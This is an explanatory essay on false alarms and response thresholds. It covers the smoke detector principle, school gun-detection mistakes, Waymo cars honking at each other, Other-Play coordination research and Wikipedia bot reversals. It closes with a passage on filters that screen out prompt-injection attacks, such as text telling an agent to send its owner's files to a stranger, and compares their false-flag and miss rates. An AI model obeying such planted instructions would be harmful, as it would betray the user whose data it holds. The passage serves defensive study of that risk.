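Most people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast, because one that never did so might also stay silent during a fire. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this to explain why the body's defences, such as panic, vomiting and fever, so often start when there is no threat. When danger is uncertain, and responding does little harm but failing to respond could be disastrous, a system that works well will produce many false alarms.

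His example is an animal that hears a noise which may or may not be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 per cent. This is the threshold formula in another form, because the animal uses the 100 calories whether or not the lion is there. A miss is therefore only 9,900 calories worse than a correct escape, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1 per cent.

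Nesse's conclusion that 99 per cent of such escapes will be false alarms is true of noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms is usually lower. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* allows for this in a fuller calculation. When a miss was 1,000 times as harmful as a response and half of all cues came from real danger, about half of the responses were false alarms. When a tenth of cues came from real danger, the share rose to 89 per cent. Making the cues clearer, with the averages for dangerous and harmless cues four standard deviations apart instead of two, lowered that to 65 per cent.

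The principle supports Robot B's policy of calling the guard. A ratio of 604 wasted call-outs to every useful one shows only that attacks are rare, not that the policy is wrong. But this defence relies on the response having little downside, which may be untrue in several ways.

Small losses from responding to doubtful signals can add up. Nesse doubts whether it makes sense to ban parking beside fire hydrants, since the chance that a fire engine needs a particular hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000 and the lost parking accumulates over decades. Each response can also be a greater burden than the last. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of when animals should flee, points out that the standard model evaluates each escape separately, and it goes on to consider animals whose energy reserves run down as they flee. Guards can similarly lose patience.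 Axelsson expected that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore them all, including the real ones.

Some responses are dangerous in themselves. Fever helps the body fight infection, but above a certain temperature it can cause seizures, so Nesse argues that when the exact level is uncertain, the body does better to err on the low side. The case for frequent false alarms applies to a machine's siren, as it does to a smoke alarm, but not to ramming, shooting or emergency braking in fast traffic, because those actions can do serious harm themselves.

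The estimated harm of a false alarm also has to include the other side's response. Toast that sets off a smoke detector can't retaliate, but a robot rammed by mistake might. If Robot A is programmed to defend itself when rammed, Robot B's mistake costs £2,500 plus any damage from the fight, so Robot B's threshold for ramming should be higher.

False alarms can produce more false alarms even without a reply. Nesse describes people who have a panic attack with no danger present and then react as if they had met a real predator, which makes another panic attack more likely. A machine could fall into the same loop if it estimated the base rate of threats from its own alarm log. Robot B flags 5.87 per cent of all encounters. If its software recorded every one of them as hostile, even though nobody had attacked, its estimate of the base rate would rise from 0.01 per cent to 5.87 per cent. Using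 Bayes' rule, it would then calculate about a 51 per cent chance of a threat after the next alarm, which is far above the threshold for ramming.

### Adding a third option

The threshold formula assumes a choice between acting and doing nothing. Most real encounters offer more options. A patrol robot could also retreat, wait, look again or ask the other machine its purpose.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer show that adding the test replaces the single threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing. If it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once. If it is between them, the doctor should test first and base the decision on the result.

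Suppose that Robot B can take a second look for £5, the price of a short delay, and call the guard only if that look also raises an alarm. Suppose too that it can retreat behind its gate, which costs £10 in lost patrol time and cuts the damage from a real attack to £10,000. The guard and the ramming, if used, both stop an attack completely. After one alarm, with a threat probability of 0.165 per cent, the options compare as follows:

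| Option | Cost if Robot A is harmless | Cost if Robot A is hostile | Average cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 | £50,000 | £83 |
| Ram at once | £2,500 | £0 | £2,496 |
| Call the guard at once | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Retreat behind the gate | £10 | £10,000 | £27 |
| Look again, then call the guard if needed | £8 | £1,475 | £10 |

Calling the guard was the right choice when the only alternative was to do nothing, but it costs five times as much as looking again first. With a second look as an option, the guard example has two thresholds instead of the single one at 0.1 per cent. Doing nothing is best when the chance of a real threat is below about 0.016 per cent, looking again is best from there up to about 2.8 per cent, and calling at once is best above that.

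The guard has a more drastic effect on ramming, which no probability of attack can justify once the guard is available. Ramming does more harm than the guard if Robot A is harmless and prevents no more if it is hostile. Elkan's general rule is that a decision can be ruled out if some alternative is at least as good whatever the truth turns out to be.

### What a second look can and cannot do

The second look is worth including in the table because its errors are assumed to be independent of the first look's. An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds of a threat by about 16.6, its sensitivity divided by its false-alarm rate. A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by 16.6 again, bringing the probability of a threat to about 2.7 per cent. If the second look finds nothing, the probability drops to about one in 19,000, and Robot B can safely carry on.

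Even after two alarms, there is a 97 per cent chance that Robot A is harmless. The remaining 3 per cent chance that it is hostile is ample reason to call a guard, but it is below the 4.8 per cent needed to justify ramming. If ramming and doing nothing were the only choices, spending £5 on just one more look would be a waste, because neither result could change the decision. Three independent alarms would raise the chance of hostility to about 31 per cent, above the threshold.

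Errors often share a cause. If the first camera mistook a greeting for a strike because of the raised arm, a second camera running the same software will probably do so too. If the second look repeats half of the first look's false alarms, two alarms raise the probability of an attack only to about 0.3 per cent. If it repeats all of them, the second alarm adds no information. A check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as a radio query or a call to the neighbouring site, is more informative than another pass over the same half-second of video.

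Treating the second look as a yes or no can also make it seem less useful than it is. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the two-threshold model recommends too little testing when it reduces a graded medical result to positive or negative. A machine that keeps the scores from both looks can distinguish a weak alarm from a strong one.

A system can also wait after a doubtful signal to gather more evidence before it responds. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* looks at computer networks where few users are hackers, and calculates how long a firm should wait after an alarm before acting against the suspect. In simulations, a simplified version of the waiting rule did better than either applying Bayes' rule to each alarm or acting after a fixed number of alarms. A hacker can do damage during the wait, so how long to wait depends on how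 fast the damage grows.

### When there is no time

Time pressure is the best argument for a drastic response, such as an all-or-nothing panic reaction, which is wasteful but fast. Nesse also tells the lion story with an impala, and *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* observes that the impala could investigate the noise if it had time, but that being slow would also be risky.

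In the robot example, suppose that some attackers would do their damage while Robot B was taking its second look. Looking again would still be better on average than calling the guard at once, unless about half of all attackers were that quick. The probability of a threat is only 0.165 per cent, so a short delay does little harm on average. The argument for speed gets stronger as that probability rises, so it is strongest when the signal is not very doubtful.

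If an attack takes two seconds, neither a guard nor a second look will help, which rules out the two least disruptive options in the table that give full protection. Robot B can still retreat, because it can start moving before it has determined whether Robot A is attacking. With the table's figures, Robot B should do nothing if the probability of an attack is below about 0.025 per cent, retreat if it is between that and about 20 per cent, and ram only if it is higher. If Robot B couldn't retreat, ramming would become the right choice at 4.8 per cent, so the option of retreat raises the threshold for ramming about fourfold.

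Road vehicles already have a version of this fallback. Anderson and Shumailov note that some countries require a self-driving car to have a separate safety system that slows it down and stops it in its lane when the main software becomes confused. They add that even this is hard, because cars at road works often can't identify their lane. Needless stops also do little harm only if few cars make them. If the same misleading image stopped many cars, the stops would also cause traffic jams.

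## What happens when people and machines misread each other?

Most operators have a person check a doubtful alarm before it can trigger a drastic response. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, three officials checked an alarm about a pupil with a bag of crisps, decided he had no gun and cancelled it, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes later.

### From alert to armed police

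Taki Allen, 16, was waiting for a lift home with three friends after football practice. Kelleher reports in *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that the crisps were a snack from their coach. The school's security cameras run Omnilert, gun-detection software from a Virginia company of the same name. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, the county's schools bought it in 2023 and have a three-year, $2.6 million contract. The software searches camera images for people and the objects around them, and sends an alert when it detects a possible gun.

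Most of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* adds the dispatch time from a lawsuit the four boys filed a year later.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends out an alert for review. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it. |
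| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local station because it is after hours. |
| 7:21 pm | The police dispatch officers, according to the lawsuit. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen recalls seeing about eight police cars and officers pointing guns at him as he put his hands up. The lawsuit alleges that there were at least six cars and that officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found no gun.

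Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image before the school system received it. In The Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, company spokesman Blake Mitchell says they verified the image and forwarded it within seconds because it closely resembled someone holding a gun. The district's safety staff did not think the object was a gun, but the principal, who looked last, reported it to the police.

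### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Maryland's Inspector General for Education examined how this happened. The principal received the alert as a text message, opened the linked video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general concluded that someone zooming in on the boy's hand on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff and spoken to the police, who said that officers had already cleared the grounds.

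The boys' lawyers give a different account. In WMAR's *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Lon Engel says that the principal overrode the cancellation and questions her authority to do so. The lawsuit alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the school's officer a screenshot of Allen. Omnilert says that everyone who received the alert also received the cancellation. She could still have missed the message, but Engel points out that she had photos and video of the object. Even without the cancellation, she could have judged for herself that it was a crisp packet.

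She was not supposed to validate or cancel the alert. Under the district's rules, only its central safety staff do that, and other employees are notified "for awareness purposes". The rule does not seem to have been widely understood. The district's spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school's officer, then clarified that administrators should work directly with the central office. The district told investigators that principals had received in-person training before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because the district supplied no attendance logs.

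The notification settings made the mistake more likely. According to the lawsuit, the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert, so the alarm reached them before the district's reviewers had judged it. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Any one of them could start an armed response with a phone call, so the cancellation could prevent one only if all of them saw and acted on it.

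Long recipient lists are risky even when each recipient is careful. Suppose each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police. The chance that somebody calls is about 3 per cent with three recipients and about 14 per cent with 15. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk grows with the length of the list whatever the exact figure.

People can also leave out the doubts about an alarm when they pass it on. Omnilert had sent an image for review with, according to the lawsuit, a 90 per cent confidence rating. Nineteen minutes later, the first officer was responding to a report of a person with a weapon. That description did not mention the software or the people who had looked at the image and seen crisps.

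The officers may have been able to correct the mistake. Len Kamdang, another of the boys' lawyers, says all the officers had photos of Allen holding the packet, and the lawsuit alleges that they failed to review the picture before drawing their guns. Engel also asks why none of the ten police recipients told the responding officers that the alert was false. Soon after the incident, the police said the officers had acted "appropriately and proportionally" on the information they had. According to WMAR, the inspector general's report warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

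### What looked like a gun?

The inspector general found that the software had flagged the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, not the crisp packet itself. Allen was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

Omnilert's spokesman blamed the lighting, the colouring of the packet and the way Allen was holding it. He added that the image still looks like a gun to most people, even when they know it isn't one. The police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps. Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* (2025) quotes Allen describing his pose as "two hands and one finger out".

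The company said its privacy policy prevented it from sharing the image, so outsiders couldn't judge it. However, according to the lawsuit, the three officials recognised the crisps and cancelled the alert within two minutes, which counts against Omnilert's claim about "most people".

The finding about the hand also seems to conflict with the district's statement that all alerts are based on objects, not individuals. A detector that responds to how someone holds an object can misclassify a harmless pose as threatening, much as violence detectors do with a high five.

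### The question of bias

Allen and the other three boys are black, and the inspector general had received complaints that the software targeted pupils of colour. The investigation found no bias. According to The Banner, the reason given was that the software does not consider race or gender and focuses solely on a moving object.

Software that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if dark skin against a dark background makes the outline of a hand harder to detect. This possibility does not show that Omnilert is biased, and one false alarm cannot show whether it is. A convincing test would compare how often the system wrongly flags pupils from different groups when they do similar things.

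Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejects the finding. He also asks whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white. That question is about the principal's decision, so a finding about the software can't answer it.

### What "fewer than 1 per cent" means

Omnilert has sent the county's staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general reported that fewer than 1 per cent of them required staff to contact the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* turns this into a finding that 99 per cent of the alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar claim to the lawsuit.

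The inspector general's figure measures how often staff needed the police, which is not the same as the detector's error rate. If the software flags the holstered pistol of a police officer on duty at a school, it has correctly detected a gun, but nobody needs to call the police. A realistic prop in a school play would not need police either, but whether that alert counts as false depends on whether the software is meant to find guns or things that look like guns. The figure also does not show how many of the alerts passed to the police involved real weapons. Even so, most of the software's alerts were probably false, since guns are rare in schools and rare threats produce mostly false alarms.

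Engel, who represents the boys, puts the number of false positives in the county at 12 a day. WMAR does not say where he got the figure, but it fits with the thousands of alerts since 2023. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras on the system, so at 12 a day each camera would produce a false positive only about once every two years. The people who check the alerts would still be interrupted several times a day.

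### The lawsuit

Allen and his friends sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the organisations representing them, lists the defendants in *Omnilert Litigation* as Omnilert, the county, its board of education and individual school and police officials. The boys allege that the police unlawfully stopped and searched them, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*, quotes their allegation that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" against false alerts.

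The plaintiffs want damages and an order barring the schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The lawsuit also cites text messages in which the principal and the school's officer joked about the crisps afterwards.

Omnilert has apologised for what the boys went through but defends its design. It says it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Eberhart (2026), in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*, described the case on 24 November as a test of whether vendors are liable for false alarms. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

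### A clarinet that trained reviewers took for a rifle

At Kenwood, the district's reviewers stopped the alert, but somebody else revived it. Seven weeks later, human reviewers did not stop a false alert at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida.

That school uses ZeroEyes, a rival system. Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that when the software detects a possible weapon, it sends footage to analysts at the company's monitoring centre, who confirm the alert before notifying the school or police. On 9 December 2025, the analysts confirmed an alert about a person in camouflage with a suspected rifle at his shoulder. The school went into lockdown and an officer searched the classrooms. Dispatchers then looked at the image more closely and told the officer that the rifle might be a musical instrument. He found a pupil in costume, with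 a clarinet, hiding with others in the band room.

For *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025), WKMG obtained the police report, which makes the mistake easier to understand. The boy was wearing camouflage and a tactical vest, and he was holding the clarinet like a shouldered rifle. His clothes and posture suggested a threat. Somebody at the school could have explained that it was a themed dress-up day, which the image did not show.

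In The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo says that neither the company nor the school thinks it made an error, and that sending the police was better than not sending them. The superintendent told a parent that the system had worked as intended. The principal asked families to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy told police he hadn't realised how he was holding the clarinet.

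Alaimo adds that school and police officials want an alert even if there is only "a fraction of a doubt". This is the smoke detector principle, but a lockdown and an armed search do much more harm than a false smoke alarm. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network, who also spoke to The Washington Post, warned of the danger when armed police enter a school looking for a shooter.

### Automation bias and other reasons to say yes

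Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Vendors and school officials often answer concerns about false alarms by pointing to the human check. After the false alarm at Kenwood, for instance, the superintendent said that the software looks for certain features "and then humans have to verify them" (CBS News, *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*). But that check is not independent if the software's verdict influences the person doing it.

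Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union argues that this influence is hard to resist. When a computer flags an object as a gun and seconds may be critical, he told The Washington Post, the reviewer will err on the side of calling it a weapon.

His argument combines two different causes. A reviewer might see a rifle because the software has already reported one, which is automation bias. A reviewer with a low response threshold might instead judge the picture independently, decide the object is probably a clarinet, and still pass the alert on because ignoring a real rifle would be far worse. Alaimo's defence of the Florida alert sounds more like a low threshold than automation bias, though he also says the image strongly resembled a shooter.

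A reviewer who sincerely sees a rifle would need a different remedy from one who deliberately forwards doubtful cases. Better training in recognising guns won't change the second reviewer's decision, and raising the threshold won't help the first. Researchers could tell the two apart by showing reviewers the same images with and without the software's verdict. If reviewers reported fewer guns without it, the difference would measure the software's influence. The Kenwood and Florida incidents offer no such comparison, so they show that human checks can fail, but not how much automation bias contributed.

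The way reviewers work may encourage the bias. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* reports that the screens at ZeroEyes' monitoring centre stay blank until the software identifies a gun, so reviewers see only images already flagged as suspected weapons. Capturing the image, validating it and sending officers reportedly takes less than five seconds in total, which leaves reviewers little time to consider a harmless explanation, such as a school dress-up day.

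Frequent false alarms can instead make people trust a machine too little. Axelsson expected this in security officers, and Klinger calls it "alarm fatigue". Someone who trusts the machine too much in the first month could trust it too little by the twelfth and might then dismiss a real alert.

### The gun that the cameras missed

Vendors defend frequent false alarms by arguing that a system that raised fewer alarms might miss a shooting. Omnilert's system missed one at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025, when a 17-year-old pupil fired ten shots in the cafeteria within 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old and wounded another pupil before killing himself.

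The system was running at the time. Omnilert told Undark that there were cameras at the location, but the gunman did not brandish the weapon in view of any camera running gun detection. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reports that he was too far from the cameras for the system to detect the gun. On either account, the software had no usable image of the gun to classify, so making it more willing to call an object a gun would not have helped.

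Police response time would have been a problem even if the camera had a perfect view. At Kenwood, a quick response still took about two minutes from dispatch to the first officer's arrival, while the Nashville gunman needed only 17 seconds. An alert could have brought police in time only if a camera had seen the weapon well before he started shooting.

There is little evidence that such systems prevent shootings, though the Antioch case does not prove them useless, since a gunman elsewhere might carry a rifle openly across a car park. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how successful they are in real settings. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but according to Undark that count includes fake guns. Jacobs notes that the company has released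 little data on its accuracy or false alarms.

Landymore's *Under the Radar* reports that a survivor of the shooting has sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. Omnilert therefore faces one lawsuit over a missed gun and another over a false alarm. Raising the response threshold would make claims like Allen's less likely, but it would also make the system more likely to miss a gun that the cameras can see.

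### When people misread the robot

People also mistake machines' harmless movements for threats, as Shumailov may have done with the delivery robot near Berkeley.

How a robot begins an encounter affects this risk. In the hidden-operator experiment, people inferred urgency from the robot's approach, and Holthaus and Wachsmuth chose a glance over a wave for their receptionist robot. But both examples concern polite meetings, and people can sense urgency without feeling afraid. Neither example shows how many people would run from a robot, or hit it, if they met it on a dark street.

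If somebody did hit it, self-defence law might excuse them. Common-law systems generally allow reasonable force against what a person believes to be an imminent attack, even if the belief is mistaken. Many American states require the mistake to be reasonable. Under English law, the belief only has to be honest, but if it was unreasonable, that counts as evidence that it may not have been honest.

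These rules assume a human attacker. A robot is property, so the person would usually be accused of damaging it, and a defence lawyer might argue necessity instead of self-defence because a machine can't commit a crime. A court would still consider what the person believed and whether the force was proportionate. Someone who shoved away a 35-kilogram humanoid swinging its arms at head height would have a good case, but it would be hard to defend smashing a knee-high delivery robot for blocking the pavement, since the person could have walked around it, as Shumailov did.

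What counts as a reasonable mistake may change as robots become more familiar. Fear is easier to excuse today because few people know whether a humanoid that stumbles towards them is malfunctioning, and news reports often describe such stumbles as attacks. If the robot hits back, its owner cannot make a similar argument, because a robot has no life to defend and the law allows only limited force to protect property.

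### How a frightened reaction becomes the next alarm

Frightened people may run, shout, raise their arms or reach into a pocket even if they have done nothing wrong. Any of these actions can look like confirmation to an observer who already suspects an attack.

The boys at Kenwood avoided this by staying still. According to the lawsuit, an officer later thanked them for not running away and said that running "would have been a real problem". Allen said he had put the empty packet in his pocket before the police arrived. If he had reached for it to show them what the camera had detected, the officers would have seen someone they suspected of having a gun reach into his pocket.

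A robot could make the same mistake with no police officer involved. Suppose the detector on Robot B, the patrol robot from the earlier example, raises a false alarm when a person waves. With the same figures, the probability of an attack is 0.165 per cent. Robot B drives closer for a second look. The person, frightened by the approaching machine, throws up an arm to protect his face, and the detector flags that too. Such errors are plausible because the models that Baker and colleagues tested often misclassified victims as aggressors.

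The person then shoves the robot away, which sets off a third alarm. If the software treats all three alarms as independent evidence, it calculates the probability of an attack as about 31 per cent, which is high enough to justify ramming when the only alternative is to do nothing.

But Robot B caused both of the later movements. Suppose that 90 per cent of attackers and 60 per cent of harmless people would react to a robot driving at them in a way that sets off the detector. Each reaction should then multiply the odds of an attack by only 1.5, the ratio of 90 to 60. After all three alarms, the probability of an attack would be about 0.37 per cent instead of 31 per cent. To calculate this, the software would have to account for what the robot had just done, but a detector that classifies each clip separately has no record of that.

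## What happens when both sides are machines?

In late July 2024, empty driverless taxis in a San Francisco car park began waking people who lived beside it before dawn by honking at each other. Waymo had rented the lot for its taxis to wait and recharge between rides.

### A warning meant for human drivers

Waymo had recently programmed its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, Vishay Nihalani, the company's director of product and operations, said that honking helps prevent collisions with vehicles whose drivers are distracted. InsideEVs describes the feature working as intended when a Waymo honked at a garbage truck that was backing towards it at a red light. In CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, the company says the feature had been "working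 great in the city" but that it hadn't expected so much honking in its own car parks.

A vehicle reversing on the street usually has a human driver who may not have looked behind, but in the car park the reversing vehicle was usually another Waymo, whose sensors cover every direction and had presumably already detected the car behind it. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo explained that the cars did not recognise each other as Waymos and honked as they would at human drivers.

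The cars' sensors correctly detected a vehicle reversing close by, but the software treated ordinary parking as a collision risk. The move from street to car park also lowered the base rate of danger among reversing vehicles. Few vehicles reverse towards a taxi in traffic, but some of those that do are dangerous. In a car park they do it all the time, and when they are all Waymos, hardly any need a warning.

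### Why the first patch was not enough

Waymo updated the software, and the honking inside the lot stopped. The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake* describes what happened next, based on the account of Sophia Tung, a software engineer who lived next door and ran a livestream of the lot. On the first night after the update, several cars missed the entrance, drove into a cul-de-sac beside her building, got stuck behind each other and honked. Waymo then barred its cars from the cul-de-sac, and a couple of quiet days followed.

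That weekend, so many cars returned at once that a queue formed in the street. One car reversed towards those waiting behind it. The next car honked and backed up too, which set off the car behind that one, and so on down the line.

The Verge infers that the patch applied only inside the car park. If so, Waymo fixed the problem where it had noticed it but did not change the assumption about human drivers, so the honking came back wherever Waymos bunched up outside the car park. After a further update, Nihalani apologised on Tung's livestream on 19 August, and residents told NBC Bay Area that the honking had stopped.

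The cars in the queue were reacting to movement, not to the horns. Each one backed up, presumably to make room, which gave the car behind it a reason to honk and back up too. This is why it matters that the cars were identical. Suppose the first of ten queuing cars reverses. If every car follows the same rule, all ten reverse. If only one vehicle in 50 reacts that way, an average of 1.02 reverse, because the next vehicle nearly always has an ordinary driver, who doesn't continue the chain.

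None of the reports mentions a crash or an injury, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 794*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists local residents among those harmed, because they lost sleep. According to Waymo, no car honked in response to another car's honk, and the chain in the street could go no further than the last car in the queue. The case therefore shows how machines can set each other off with harmless manoeuvres, but it doesn't show machines fighting.

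### When each machine has learned its own convention

Waymo's cars ran the same software, but the two patrol robots from the earlier example come from different makers, so Robot A and Robot B may interpret a raised arm differently. Researchers study a version of this problem called zero-shot coordination, in which programs have to cooperate with partners they have never trained with.

Programs often learn cooperative games through self-play, in which one program controls all the players and keeps whatever behavior raises the score. The players develop private signals, which are conventions, like greetings.

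*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without talking, and score one point if they choose the same one. Players trained together might always choose the fourth lever and never fail. But if another pair has settled on the seventh, a player from the first pair and a player from the second will never score together.

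Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9 points. Strangers should choose that one, because it is the only lever they can both single out. The other nine are interchangeable, so two strangers choosing among them at random would match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Players trained together through self-play never settle on the 0.9 lever, because they can always do better by agreeing on one of the others.

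Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues propose, discourages private signals by randomly relabelling the game for each player, so that one player's red cards might be the other's blue ones. A signal that depends on a particular colour then fails, and the players have to find a strategy that works under any labelling.

The researchers tested this on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on hints from their partners. A perfect score is 25. For each training method they produced 12 programs, which differed in their network design and random starting point, and then paired them with each other:

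| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play programs played very well with the partners they had trained with, but were nearly useless with programs trained separately, even when those had learned the same game by the same method. In one mismatched pair that Hu and colleagues examined, one program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

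A raised arm could be misread in the same way. Suppose Robot B's maker trained its robots among copies of themselves, and in that group a raised arm always came just before one robot shoved past another at a gate. That training would give Robot B good reason to expect a shove when Robot A raises its arm in greeting. Neither robot is defective, and both makers could test their robots thoroughly against their own kind and find nothing wrong, just as the 2.52 could not be predicted from the score of 23.97.

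The comparison with Hanabi is limited. Its players share a score, so they have no reason to attack each other, and the programs have no label for a threat. The experiment shows that separately trained machines can attach different meanings to the same signal, but not that they would interpret an unfamiliar signal as hostile.

People also struggled with the private signals. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. Too many mistakes ended 85 per cent of the self-play games early, compared with 45 per cent of the Other-Play games.

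### Would a shared training method help?

If the makers of both patrol robots used Other-Play, the robots might coordinate better, though perhaps not by greeting each other. Other-Play would randomly swap the meanings of gestures during training, so no gesture would have a conventional meaning. The robots would have to rely on actions that have the same effect whatever the other side has learned, such as backing away, which leaves more space between them. A raised arm might still matter because it is physically in a position to strike.

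*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this loss of signals. It uses a game in which two separately trained players must pick the same card without communicating, and points out that Other-Play leaves them nothing to coordinate on. It proposes letting each player detect what the other is attending to, so that they can settle on the same card during the game. People do something similar when they glance at each other before greeting.

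Two companies would also write their own versions of any shared method, and small differences in the code might bring the problem back. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Yokai, another cooperative game. They wrote 22 variants of an Other-Play program, trained each one eight times, and discarded the 11 variants that played badly even with their own training partners. Separately trained programs averaged 4.89 points when paired within the same variant and 4.85 when paired across variants, a difference well within the margin of error.

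This is encouraging for companies that agree on a method, but the makers of the patrol robots haven't agreed on anything. The evidence is also limited, because one team wrote all the variants, and Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one underlying learning algorithm. Other-Play can also do worse in larger groups. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play's average score in three-player Hanabi fell from 23.98 points among training partners to 17.36 in mixed groups.

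Machines trained separately can still work well together. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes simulated drivers that learned by self-play in five independent training runs. Drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run. A plausible reason is that driving leaves less to convention than a card game does. Lanes run in one direction, and a car blocking the way is an obstacle whatever conventions a driver has learned. If that is right, two robots should misread each other less often in a marked corridor than in an open yard, where they have to work out who goes first.

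### The Wikipedia bots that undid each other's edits

Bots written by different people have interacted on Wikipedia for more than two decades. Volunteers run them to correct links, remove vandalism and do other routine work, and sometimes one bot reverses another's edit.

In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over its first ten years. On the English edition, a bot undid other bots' edits 105 times on average, while a human editor undid other people's edits about three times. Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's edits for years. The researchers described these exchanges as unintended fights between bots that were all supposed to help.

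Geiger and Halfaker disputed this later the same year in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They repeated the count, but also read the comments that bots attach to their edits and looked into each bot's purpose. Most of the supposed fights turned out to be routine maintenance.

Redirects can make two bots appear to be in conflict when they aren't. Suppose an article moves from title A to title B, and a bot points an old link at B. A year later, editors decide that A was the better title and move the article back, so another bot points the link at A again. In the edit history, the second bot has reversed the first, but both edits were correct when the bots made them, and only the editors choosing the title disagreed.

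Counting reversals is itself a way of detecting conflict, and here it produced a great many false alarms. Bots also make far more edits than people do, so they have more opportunities to reverse each other even if they never disagree. Two bots with incompatible rules can undo each other's work indefinitely, and Geiger and Halfaker didn't claim that bots never conflict. But a long record of reversals between machines is weak evidence of a fight unless somebody has checked what the machines were doing.

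### Harmless messages that a filter blocks

A software agent that reads emails or web pages can come across text written to hijack it, such as an instruction to send its owner's files to a stranger. Developers therefore put filters in front of their models to block malicious prompts, and these filters sometimes block harmless ones too.

Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *VLMShield*, built such a filter for vision-language models. It converts the text and image in a prompt into 1,536 numbers, and a small neural network then labels the prompt harmless or malicious. They compared it with several rivals on two collections of harmless prompts, MM-Vet and MMBench, and on HADES, a collection of attacks that use doctored images. The figures below are for filters that screen prompts before they reach the model, which in this test was LLaVA-1.5:

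| Filter | Harmless MM-Vet prompts flagged | Harmless MMBench prompts flagged | HADES attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | 3.67% | 0.16% | 2.13% |
| CIDER | 6.72% | 2.54% | 51.86% |
| MirrorCheck | 10.59% | 9.83% | 23.09% |
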